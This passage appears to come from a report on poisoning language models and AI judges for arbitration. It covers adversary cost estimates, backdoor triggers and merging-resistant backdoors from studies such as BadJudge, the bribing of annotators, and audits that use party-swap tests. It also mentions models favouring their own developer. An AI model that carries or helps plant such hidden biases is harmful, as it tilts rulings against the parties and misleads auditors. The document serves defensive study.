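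Parikh suspects that the new preferences come from the other models that judge which answer is better. In the only pipeline where a single model, GPT-4o, did the judging, the picks moved about eight points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. All three pipelines come from one laboratory, and in one of them the models' actual answers changed only at a later stage, so the exact step that introduces the preferences is uncertain. Still, Graf and colleagues stopped before preference optimisation, which could have erased or strengthened what remained of their tilt.

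The trend with size may not be general, either. Zhang and colleagues tested models up to five times as large as Graf's biggest, included preference optimisation, and saw no clear effect of size on untriggered preferences. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) found the larger of two models more affected, but they used fine-tuning and a dialect that worked as a trigger. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a commercial judge's size protects it from a planted preference.

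### Number, share or competition

How hard it is to tilt a model toward one party depends heavily on whether the effect is determined by the amount of poisoned text or by its share of the training text. For backdoors, evidence from pretraining suggests that the amount matters, at least when the backdoor makes the model output gibberish. Nobody has shown which one matters for a preference that appears without a trigger.

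Graf's results offer a hint. Multiplying each poison rate by the size of the training set gives the number of poisoned tokens, and models with similar numbers shifted by similar amounts after pretraining:

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift after pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
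| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In both comparisons, the share differs tenfold but the shift hardly changes. The amount may matter rather than the share, but because the models also differ in size, the results could also arise if share mattered and larger models learned more readily from the same share. Separating these explanations would require training models of the same size on different amounts of clean text.

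The relevant share might instead be the share of what people write about the party. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested how true and false statements compete in training. It continued the training of four models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 subjects and varied how many of the statements were false. When 10% were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when 90% or more were false.

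True statements therefore protected the models well as long as they were a large majority. But the training text contained only these statements, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model trains on a few thousand comments alongside years of news coverage. If the result carries over, a regional insurer that few people write about could tilt a model more easily than Boeing could, and models would also be easier to tilt on disputes in languages with little text online.

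### What an untriggered tilt might cost

Nobody seems to have published a cost for this kind of bias. The following rough estimate is a new calculation that combines Graf and colleagues' results, and it inherits all their uncertainties. The lowest dose that shifted their largest model was

0.001% × 52 billion = 520,000 tokens

The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so this dose is about 10,400 comments. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the adversary would have to attempt

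10,400 / 0.0013 ≈ 8 million pages

Most pages have no comments, so the adversary would have to place only about 260,000 comments. At $1 each, they would cost $260,000, about 40 times the cost of getting 250 documents into the data.

The experiment added 40 texts to the training data, each repeated about 260 times. Spam filters would easily catch repetition on that scale, and nobody has tested whether varied text works as well.

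A commercial judge will have trained on far more than 52 billion tokens. If the attack depends only on the number of the adversary's comments in the training data, it still costs $260,000, which a large insurer could afford. If it depends on their share of the data, 2 million comments would have to be included in the training data of a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. To achieve that, the adversary would have to place about 51 million comments, on three quarters of all the pages with comments in a Common Crawl release, which is hardly possible for anyone.

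### Medical falsehoods

A much lower cost figure has circulated since early 2025. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, a popular public training set, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing under $100 to generate.

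The $100 pays only for writing the articles. If they reached the training set at the same rate as comments, about 4% of those placed, the adversary would have to place a million of them. At $1 each, that would cost $1 million, 10,000 times as much as writing them. The estimate also assumes that the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the training data, since it keeps the rate at 0.001% for a much larger training set. If success depends on the total amount of poison instead, the attack would need fewer articles.

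The size of the effect is harder to judge because TechSpot gives no figure for a clean model. It reports that more than 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information at the lowest poisoning rate. Instruction tuning didn't repair the damage, according to TechSpot, but it removed most of the shift in Graf's experiment. A false claim about a drug may be harder to remove than a preference between two companies, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this. The researchers simulated the attack on the Pile. NYU Langone, their own institution, describes them as injecting misinformation into models such as GPT-4, but no outsider could have altered GPT-4's training data in this way.

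Later work supports parts of the result but doesn't replicate it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers only prompts and fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to text from the web. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained an existing model on false statements, in one case about the spleen. The model scored eight points lower than before on a general benchmark of 14,042 questions, but a model trained on matching true statements scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained on false statements. This agrees with Alber's finding that benchmark scores don't expose planted falsehoods.

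Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's output against a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. An evaluator can't use the same method for disputes, because no database lists which party deserves to win.

### From likelier sentences to different verdicts

Even a large shift in Graf's score might leave rulings unchanged. The score compares two sentences when the model has no evidence about either company. A judge reads a contract, two submissions and the exhibits, which in most cases should far outweigh a faint preference between names. The companies in each pair are also rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, whereas an insurer in a claims dispute faces a customer the model has never encountered. A model that rates one insurer above another needn't favour it over a policyholder. The experiment most closely resembles an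 evaluation in which an AI judge compares the products of two competing companies.

Tian and Rizoiu measured how far a planted belief carries over into decisions. They trained eight models further on text that gave the wrong capital for certain countries, with 1,000 statements per country. The models then played a guessing game that never appeared in the training text. A board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so only the model's answers can change the pick.

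Five of the eight models gave these results:

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital, after true statements | Game picks false capital, after false statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

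Across all eight, the false training almost completely reversed the direct answer but raised false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. Some of this gap arises because the game's rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the gap was present before the rule applied. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer matched the false capital on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

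The poison also caused other mistakes. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, but it picked the false capital only ten points more often. The remaining errors were picks of cities that nobody had promoted. If an AI judge behaved similarly, a planted preference could make it less reliable in general, and an evaluator who counted only the extra wins for one party would miss part of the damage.

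A judge can also answer a direct question correctly and still be biased. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick switched from the true capital to the false one. Its preference for the truth in those cases had, on average, shrunk almost to nothing without reversing, so a test that recorded only the preferred answer showed no change. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities should record how strongly it prefers an answer as well as which one.

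A model's stated preference can also depend on how the question is worded. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then asked for a recommendation and a final pick. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the brand most often named. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but most often picked Brooks. Asking a judge what it thinks of an insurer may therefore reveal little about how it would rule. The survey also found a preference that can arise without an adversary. Anthropic's models recommended the company's own Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. A judge shouldn't decide disputes or comparisons that involve its own developer.

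Planted beliefs can also appear in a model's written reasons. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on misleading Facebook posts that blamed arsonists for Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterward, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Most of the questions hadn't mentioned arson. Across three training runs, the number of answers with this claim ranged from two to eight out of 12. In a dispute over fire insurance, a judge with this belief could treat an allegation of arson as more plausible than the evidence allows, even without any preference for the insurer's name.

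If a fifth of the insurer's 20,000 disputes a year are close, and a shift of 2.3 points carried over in full to those cases, its overall share of wins would rise by about half a point. At $3,000 per dispute, that is worth roughly $280,000 a year, enough to repay the $260,000 for comments within a year. This assumes that the effect depends on the amount of poison rather than its share of the training data, that moderators leave the comments up, and that the 2.3 points aren't noise. If the insurer's rulings moved as little as most of the picks in the guessing game, it would take many years to recover the money and would risk exposure throughout.

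Fine-tuning examples written by an adversary have biased models' decisions about named groups. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) biased a model against graduates of one university. A system that used the model to screen job applicants then selected those graduates 27 percentage points less often than other applicants.

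## Poisoning the examples that train a judge

When an arbitration body fine-tunes a judge, the training set pairs each past case with the outcome the judge should reach. An adversary who can add cases to that set, or change some of the outcomes, can train the judge directly to rule for an insurer, rather than putting praise for the insurer on the web and hoping it influences verdicts.

### Who supplies the examples

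Past awards come from the arbitration body's own archive or from parties that kept copies. For example, the American Arbitration Association used past construction awards to develop its AI arbitrator. Human arbitrators decided the old cases, but a party that supplies copies can choose which awards to include.

Expert labels come from people who read a case and mark the right outcome, or read two answers and mark the better one. Developers often hire outside contractors for this, and Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors. Judges that evaluate other AI models learn from scored answers, many of which come from public datasets or volunteers.

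A few hundred planted examples can have more effect in a judge's fine-tuning data than on the web. A developer will use most of the examples it has collected for fine-tuning, whereas only about 4% of planted comments would get into a pretraining set. A dishonest annotator also chooses the outcome that goes with the text, which someone posting a comment can't do. And fine-tuning usually comes last, so there may be no later training to weaken what the judge has learned.

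### The BadJudge experiment

Al Masoud and colleagues found that research on attacks against AI judges is still scarce. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of poisoning a judge's training examples. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of answers with scores from 1 to 5. They then had it score a second model's answers to 80 test questions. The second model represented the adversary's product, and they had trained it to put a trigger in everything it wrote.

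In the main tests they poisoned 10% of the judge's examples, or about 10,000. They tried a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure as triggers, at three levels of access:

1. *Web text.* The adversary writes text but can't set its score or decide whether it enters the training set. To imitate this, the researchers put the trigger only into answers that already had the top score, as if the adversary had posted excellent answers and waited.
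2. *A dishonest annotator.* The adversary writes the text and sets the score, but doesn't choose which examples go into training.
3. *Altered weights.* The adversary controls the whole process and could upload the finished judge for others to download. The researchers didn't edit any weights by hand. They chose which examples to poison and then trained the model as usual.

The table gives the judge's average score for the adversary's answers, before and after the poisoning:

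| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Dishonest annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Altered weights | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

The answers were poor. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used for comparison, gave them about 1.6 on average, yet at the strongest level the judge gave them nearly full marks. Two other open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, were almost as easy to poison.

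The result for web text is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Tong and colleagues describe it as a 20% score inflation, or one point on a five-point scale. The score rose with only one of the three triggers and fell slightly with the other two. The label "web text" also overstates what an adversary could do, because the test assumed that a tenth of the judge's fine-tuning examples contained the adversary's trigger, a far larger share than any comment campaign would reach.

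The paper's best-known claim is that poisoning 1% of the examples, about 1,000, triples the adversary's score. The adversary in this test had the strongest level of access, so the result doesn't show what a single dishonest annotator could do. The main text reports a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, but the appendix's detailed results give 2.03 to 4.54, which is closer to a doubling. The appendix also reports that the poisoned judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell from 45% to 22.5%, close to the 20% expected from picking one of the five scores at random. If those figures are right, the judge had become nearly useless, and a simple accuracy test would have revealed the poisoning.

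### What counted as success

Tong and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of answers that get the top score, whether or not they deserve it. An unpoisoned judge can therefore have a success rate above zero, and in one case it was 13.8%. The unpoisoned rates were higher in a second set of tests, where the adversary wanted a competitor's answers to get the lowest score. The poisoned judge gave the lowest score up to 100% of the time, but the unpoisoned judges had already given it to 61% to 81% of the answers. The change in the rate is therefore a better measure of the attack's effect than the final rate.

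The success rate can also hide an effect. In the web-text test with the rare word, it rose only from zero to 1.25%, or one answer in 80, while the average score rose by a full point.

Neither number shows how often poisoning would change who wins a dispute. The researchers' tests of a judge that picks the better of two answers are more useful for that. They compared the adversary's answers with those of another model, Gemma 9B. With the rare word and the strongest access, the adversary's share of wins rose from 22.5% to 95%. Among eight other combinations of trigger and access, only the rare word with web text raised the adversary's share, by 12.5 points. The share fell in the other seven.

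In the test that produced the 95% result, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary comparisons also fell from 79% to 54%, when a coin flip would give about 50%. An attacker would want the judge to stay accurate on those comparisons. A more careful attacker might manage this, since the scoring judge in the main test lost no accuracy with the same trigger.

### Who writes what the judge reads

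The attack works only if the trigger reaches the judge, so Tong and colleagues assumed that the adversary also controls the answers under review. This assumption is natural in a contest between AI models, where the adversary enters its own model, and in arbitration, where each party writes its own submission. In a bet, the adversary would have to write the contract or one of the sources that the judge consults.

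The researchers also tried putting the trigger in the question or the scoring criteria instead of the answer, and the average score still rose, to 3.81 and 4.44 respectively. They tested these placements only on judges that score one answer at a time. In a dispute, both sides share the same contract and rules, so a trigger there would have to indicate which side to favour.

Requiring the poisoned judge to give reasons did little to expose it. The researchers asked a larger model to flag scores that didn't fit the judge's written feedback. The larger model flagged 26% of the verdicts with the rare-word trigger and 78% of those without one.

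An adversary could also target the program that chooses the judge's evidence. Tong and colleagues poisoned a small model that ranks search results, using 20,000 of its 200,000 training passages. The model then ranked the adversary's document first in 97% of searches, so even a judge trained on clean data would have started from that document.

### Averaging the weights of several judges

The defence that Tong and colleagues recommend is to train two judges from the same starting model and average them, weight by weight:

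merged weights = 0.5 × judge A + 0.5 × judge B

Averaging the two judges keeps what they have in common, which is most of what they learned. It also dilutes the changes that make up a backdoor, which may become too weak to alter a verdict. Developers sometimes merge models anyway, to combine a judge that gives scores with one that picks winners, and merging takes almost no compute compared with training.

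In this test both judges were poisoned, which should have made the defence harder. These are the success rates with the rare-word trigger:

| Judge and access | Unpoisoned | Poisoned | After averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores answers, web text | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Scores answers, dishonest annotator | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Scores answers, altered weights | 0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Picks a winner, web text | 18.8% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
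| Picks a winner, dishonest annotator | 27.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Picks a winner, altered weights | 22.5% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

Averaging reduces the success rate to near zero, according to the paper's summary, but only for judges that give scores. A judge that picks a winner still favoured the adversary in 59% of comparisons, more than twice the unpoisoned rate, and in the web-text test averaging made the bias worse. Since most disputes have a winner and a loser, an arbitration body can't assume that the defence would work for it.

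Later research supports averaging as a defence against ordinary backdoors, but not against attackers who expect it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged a poisoned Llama model with clean ones. An ordinary backdoor that had worked every time before merging never worked afterwards. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92% to 100% of the time across four merging methods. Their models sorted and labelled short texts, so nobody knows whether the figures carry over to rulings.

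Merging can even activate a backdoor. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that behaves safely by itself and passes existing backdoor checks, but answers harmful requests when someone merges it with other models and uses the trigger. In one test that merged models by averaging, the attack's success rate was 92% with two models and zero with seven. Dilution would explain this drop, because the poisoned model contributes half of the average when two models are merged and a seventh when seven are.

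Averaging models is therefore a reasonable precaution against a dishonest annotator or supplier, who can change the examples but doesn't control the training. It works poorly against someone who uploads altered weights, because that person can design them so that the bias survives merging. An arbitration body that merges models should test the merged model as well as each original.

### How much one annotator can do

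If 100 annotators share the work equally, each supplies 1% of the labels. The dishonest annotator in the *BadJudge* tests controlled 10%, which would take ten of the hundred working together. Nobody seems to have tested how much a single annotator out of a hundred could bias a judge.

Evidence from other kinds of models is mixed. *GREAT* (2025) sums up earlier work in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better) was enough to steer a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, puts the lower end of that range at 0.5%. But *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the pairs rewarded a negative stance toward AI. Afterwards, one model took that stance in only 30% of its answers to new prompts and another in 7%.

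Both models in that test had learned to rate the planted answer higher in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but they rarely wrote such answers themselves. A judge only has to prefer these answers, so the low figures may understate the risk to judges. However, a judge always rates new answers, and the researchers didn't check whether the preference extended to new pairs.

The direction of the bias may also matter. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 evaluations in which the model's own builder was the adversary, and found it harder to plant a favourable bias than a hostile one. In a two-party dispute, a bias against the other side is just as useful, so an insurer that couldn't bias a judge in its own favour might still bias it against policyholders.

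In a small experiment reported in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tried to bias two open models in favour of a named user. They fine-tuned the models to sort security alerts into harmless and malicious, adding about 100 mislabelled alerts from that user to 1,000 ordinary ones. Both models then labelled all of that user's malicious test alerts harmless. Models trained on clean data had made the same mistake in 20% and 71% of cases.

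The experiment doesn't show that the models had learned to favour the name. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that cleared every alert would have been correct on about 85% of them, and the poisoned models' overall accuracy was 82.7%. Karlsen and Eilertsen report no separate figure for malicious alerts from other users. Running the same alerts under a different name would have shown whether the name affected the models' verdicts.

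### Biases that name nobody

An adversary can also exploit a bias that many judges already have. *BiasTrojan*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes fine-tuning six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on examples that reward common errors of judgment, such as deferring to authority or siding with the majority. A few hundred examples were enough to distort the models' verdicts. The bias also appeared on subjects outside the training examples and remained after extensive further training.

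The abstract doesn't report how far the verdicts moved, so an evaluator can't fill in Δ in the earlier inequality. To tell whether a judge has been poisoned, it is useful to compare it with the same model before fine-tuning, because unpoisoned judges also defer to authority. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible six models were to various biases. For appeals to authority, the rates ranged from 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 28.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For appeals to majority opinion, they ranged from 8.8% for o4-mini to 43.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

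A bias toward trusting experts could be worth a lot to an insurer that attaches an engineer's report to every file when its customers can't afford one. A party-swap test would miss the bias, since the report stays with the insurer's side of the case. Filters would also have trouble catching it, because text that expresses trust in an expert contains nothing false or odd. But the bias would help every other party with an expert report too, including the insurer's opponents in larger cases.

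A model's beliefs can also distort its judgment of arguments. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, 2026) asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was. A bare assertion that matched a model's trained beliefs scored 6 or 7 out of 7, while a well-made argument for the other side scored 1 or 2, even when the instructions said to judge only the rhetoric. They report that this prejudice grows most during preference optimisation. An adversary among the annotators at that stage might therefore bias later rulings without altering any examples of rulings.

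### What this route costs

The poisoned text itself costs very little. One annotator in a hundred could supply 1,000 examples, whereas an adversary would have to place about 25,000 comments, at $1 each, to get 1,000 into a pretraining set. Each percentage point of preference shift is worth $600,000 a year to the insurer in the earlier examples, so the insurer could easily afford to bribe an annotator.

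The risk of exposure is a bigger obstacle. A careful developer records who labelled each example, the annotator may talk or ask for more money, and a second annotator may disagree on the same case. If exposure would cost the insurer $50 million, a 1.2% chance of being exposed cancels out a year's gain from a one-point shift. Someone who posts comments under false names leaves much less evidence.

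Supplying old cases is safer for the insurer, because it can hand over mostly cases that it won. The documents and the human arbitrators' decisions are all genuine, and only the person who chose the files has to keep a secret. The closest test is the web-text level of *BadJudge*, where the adversary's text carried honest top scores and the effect was small and unreliable. But those examples had to teach the judge a trigger. An archive in which the insurer nearly always wins might teach the simpler lesson that insurers win, which none of these experiments tested. The arbitration body can check for selective files by asking for complete files from a fixed period and comparing the win rate with its own records.

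Altered weights are the cheapest to make. Training the *BadJudge* model took about five hours on four graphics cards, which would cost around $20 at $1 per card per hour. The hard part is getting an arbitration body to use the altered model. People commonly download models that others have modified, and Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged versions of one Qwen model on the sharing site Hugging Face. Buyers tend to choose by benchmark score, and a poisoned model can do well on benchmarks. In the test with the planted stance toward AI, the models' benchmark scores still improved, and Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned models did far better than the untuned originals they would have replaced. An arbitration body can avoid most of this risk by taking the weights from the original developer and doing the fine-tuning itself, but it then depends on whoever supplies its training examples.

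## Testing a judge by its rulings

An arbitration body that rents its judge from an AI developer usually can't see the training data or the weights, so it can only submit cases and read the rulings. That is enough to find many biases, including ones that nobody planted. Whether the body would find a planted bias this way depends on how many cases it submits and what is in them.

### What to submit

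An audit could go as follows.

1. Collect close cases on which experienced arbitrators, deciding separately, still mostly agree. In easy cases the evidence outweighs a small bias, so the ruling won't change.
2. Run every case several times unchanged, to see how often the ruling varies by chance.
3. Exchange the parties' names and run the cases again. This is the party-swap test.
4. Change one irrelevant feature at a time, such as the order of the submissions, their length or tone, or the authority a party claims.
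5. Give the same cases to other models and to human judges.

The auditor has to be sure that a feature is irrelevant. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether details such as a defendant's occupation changed the sentences that models proposed. It excluded bribery cases when testing occupation, because the law may treat occupation as relevant in those cases.

Testers should also submit cases to the judge in the same way that real cases will be submitted. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score four unpublished documents under different file names. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received an exam answer as part of the prompt, putting Claude's name in the file name raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25 out of 10. In a small follow-up using different software, the same label did not change the score of pasted text and lowered the score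 of an uploaded file. The results of auditing a model on its own may therefore not apply to the platform built on it.

### How many cases a party-swap test needs

Suppose company A sues company B, and the auditor then runs the same case with B suing A. A neutral judge favours the same side, plaintiff or defendant, both times, so each company wins once. A biased judge can make one company win both times. Chance variation can also do this, but equally often for each company. The auditor therefore counts only the cases that one company won twice, and checks whether they split evenly between the two companies.

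Let d be the departure from an even split. The number of such cases needed is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.96 / d²

The first 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real departure, and 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. The 1.96 in the result matches the first by coincidence. Detecting a departure of 19 points takes about 55 cases, and detecting one of 2.3 points takes about 3,700. Graf and colleagues measured preference shifts of these two sizes in their largest model, one before instruction tuning and one after.

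The auditor has to submit many more cases than that, because most rulings won't change. In a claims dispute, exchanging the insurer's name with the customer's would make nonsense of the file, so the auditor replaces it with another insurer's name. Suppose the insurer's own name gains it two percentage points, worth $1.2 million a year in the earlier example. The number of cases needed then depends on how steady the judge is:

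| Rulings that change with the name | Insurer wins only under its own name | Insurer wins only under the other name | Changed rulings needed | Cases to submit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 3% | 1% | 31 | About 780 |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 196 | About 2,000 |
| 30% | 16% | 14% | 1,760 | About 5,900 |

A small audit would probably miss this bias. If the audit covers 200 cases and a tenth of the rulings change, the auditor has 20 changed rulings to examine. At least 15 of them would have to favor the insurer for the result to be statistically significant, and the chance of that is about 13%.

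Testing on close cases helps more than adding cases at random. In the earlier example, a bias of two points overall was a bias of ten points among the close cases. About 240 close cases would be enough to detect it, even if 30% of rulings change when the name changes. But detecting a bias a tenth as large, still worth $120,000 a year, would take more than 23,000.

Rerunning the same few cases is no substitute for testing many different ones. Popov ran each document 152 times under each of six file names, 10,944 runs in all, for about $36. Gemini 4 Argon scored documents labelled as coming from "Chen" only 0.05 points lower on average than those from "Sergey", but that average included a bonus of 0.24 on the exam answer and a penalty of 0.35 on an excerpt from a popular book. More runs would have measured the effect on those four documents more precisely, but would not have shown the effect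 on a fifth. Case files are longer than these documents and cost more to run, but the main expense of an audit is likely to be finding enough different close cases.

An auditor who tests many parties also needs a stricter threshold. With 50 insurers and 95% confidence for each, two or three would look favoured even if the judge favoured none. Correcting for this takes about 2.2 times as many cases per insurer.

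### Biases that nobody planted

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, turned the fourth step of the audit into an automated method. They listed 12 biases, had a model alter answers or instructions to bring out each one, and checked whether the verdict changed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses a stricter measure, the share of initially correct rulings that become wrong after the change. This separates bias from cases the judge would have got wrong anyway. The first four columns of figures give that share, and the last two count changed rulings across all 12 biases:

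| Judge | Length | Order | Attractive formatting | All 12 biases | Correct rulings that became wrong | Wrong rulings that became correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 13.7% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% | 41.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 30.8% | 53.2% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |

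The changes were meant to make the wrong answer more attractive, but the last two columns show that they also corrected 291 of Claude's rulings. Much of Claude's 10.2% is therefore probably chance variation, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly biased.

Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned for judging, did worst of all. Other models fine-tuned for judging also did worse than the leading general-purpose models, though they were much smaller too. An arbitration body that fine-tunes its own judge should repeat the audit afterwards. Accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a judge can be misled. Two models were each right on about 83% of unaltered pairs, but one was twice as easy to mislead as the other.

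None of these models is recent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate judges were less biased. But MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

Comparing AI judges with human ones helps to show which preferences are unreasonable. A judge that prefers a well-formatted answer isn't necessarily biased, because people may find such an answer easier to follow too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that people chose the formatted version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. In a claims dispute, a strong preference for formatting could favour an insurer whose lawyers send neatly structured submissions over a customer who writes a plain email. As with an expert's report, a party-swap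 test would miss this.

Names alone seem to matter less. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on short descriptions of decisions in ten fields, including insurance claims and the merits of legal cases. Changing names or other signs of identity altered 2.2% of decisions, changing the prestige of a source altered 5.8%, and rephrasing the facts more positively or negatively altered 5.0%. But changing only punctuation or a single word altered about 5%, so most of these effects are no larger than the noise. Investment advice was the clear exception, with changes in the source's prestige altering 22.6% of recommendations.

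These rates also don't show which party benefits. If the rulings that change after a swap favour each party equally often, the judge may be unreliable, but it doesn't favour either party overall. An auditor therefore needs to know who gained from each changed ruling.

A model might also favour its own maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found no significant sign of this in models from seven companies when they graded other models' answers. Parikh found that Anthropic's models usually recommend Claude, so this result is somewhat reassuring, but grading an answer about a company is different from deciding a dispute in which the company is a party.

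### Models deciding legal cases

Human judges are a useful comparison, but they aren't neutral either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was remorseful in half the versions and defiant in the other half, which should have made no legal difference. The precedent supported the conviction in some versions and undermined it in others.

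The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the defiant defendant's conviction than the remorseful one's, though with so few judges the true figure could be from 8 to 61. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-4o's rulings. When the defendant was remorseful and precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the human judges. None of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so reading an AI judge's reasons may not expose a bias either.

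The 25 runs repeated one case with one model, GPT-4o, which read summaries of the longest documents. It also upheld the conviction in roughly three quarters of runs when precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a general tendency to affirm. That tendency would help whoever won in the lower court, and swapping the parties' names would not reveal it.

Hu, Xue and colleagues tested models on far more cases and found them much less neutral. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered details that should have no legal effect, producing 177,100 versions. On average, changing such a detail altered the proposed sentence in more than 15% of cases. In 14 of the 15 models, significantly more details moved sentences consistently in one direction than would be expected by chance.

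The biases often resembled those that other researchers had found in real courts, such as lighter sentences for women and heavier ones for people with rural household registration. Models that predicted real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. If an arbitration body trains its AI judge on past awards, the judge may likewise learn the arbitrators' biases along with their reasoning. But most of the models were small or mid-sized, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

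The closest published study to a party-swap test is *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026). It gave seven models descriptions of 61 violations of international law, such as an attack by one state on another, and repeated each with the two states exchanged. Another model compared each pair of answers and scored the differences in treatment from 0 to 15. All seven models treated states in conflict or political tension less evenly than invented states and states without recent conflicts, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

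Three features of this design would be useful in an audit of disputes. Invented names show how much the answers vary when a model has no opinion of either party. Rewording only the opening sentence gives a second baseline, and swapping two states in conflict or tension raised the difference 1.24 points above that baseline. The researchers also counted one-sided refusals. In 22.3% of these pairs, one model rejected the scenario as untrue for only one of the two states, and an auditor who discarded such answers would have missed the clearest unequal treatment. But the scores measure wording and reasoning, so they don't show how often the winner of a dispute would change.

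In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in 432,000 decisions and found that emotional appeals could lead to harsher verdicts. The auditor should therefore check whether a party's tone helps or hurts its case.

### What reduces the biases

Some of these biases shrink when the judge receives a warning. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added invented citations to wrong answers but not to correct ones. By default, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time. This rose to 90.6% when the prompt warned against being swayed by authority, and to 84.4% when the model instead reviewed its first verdict for bias. The warning raised the accuracy of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 51.0% to 74.8%. Yin and colleagues don't report how the models did without the citations, so some of the remaining mistakes may have nothing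 to do with authority.

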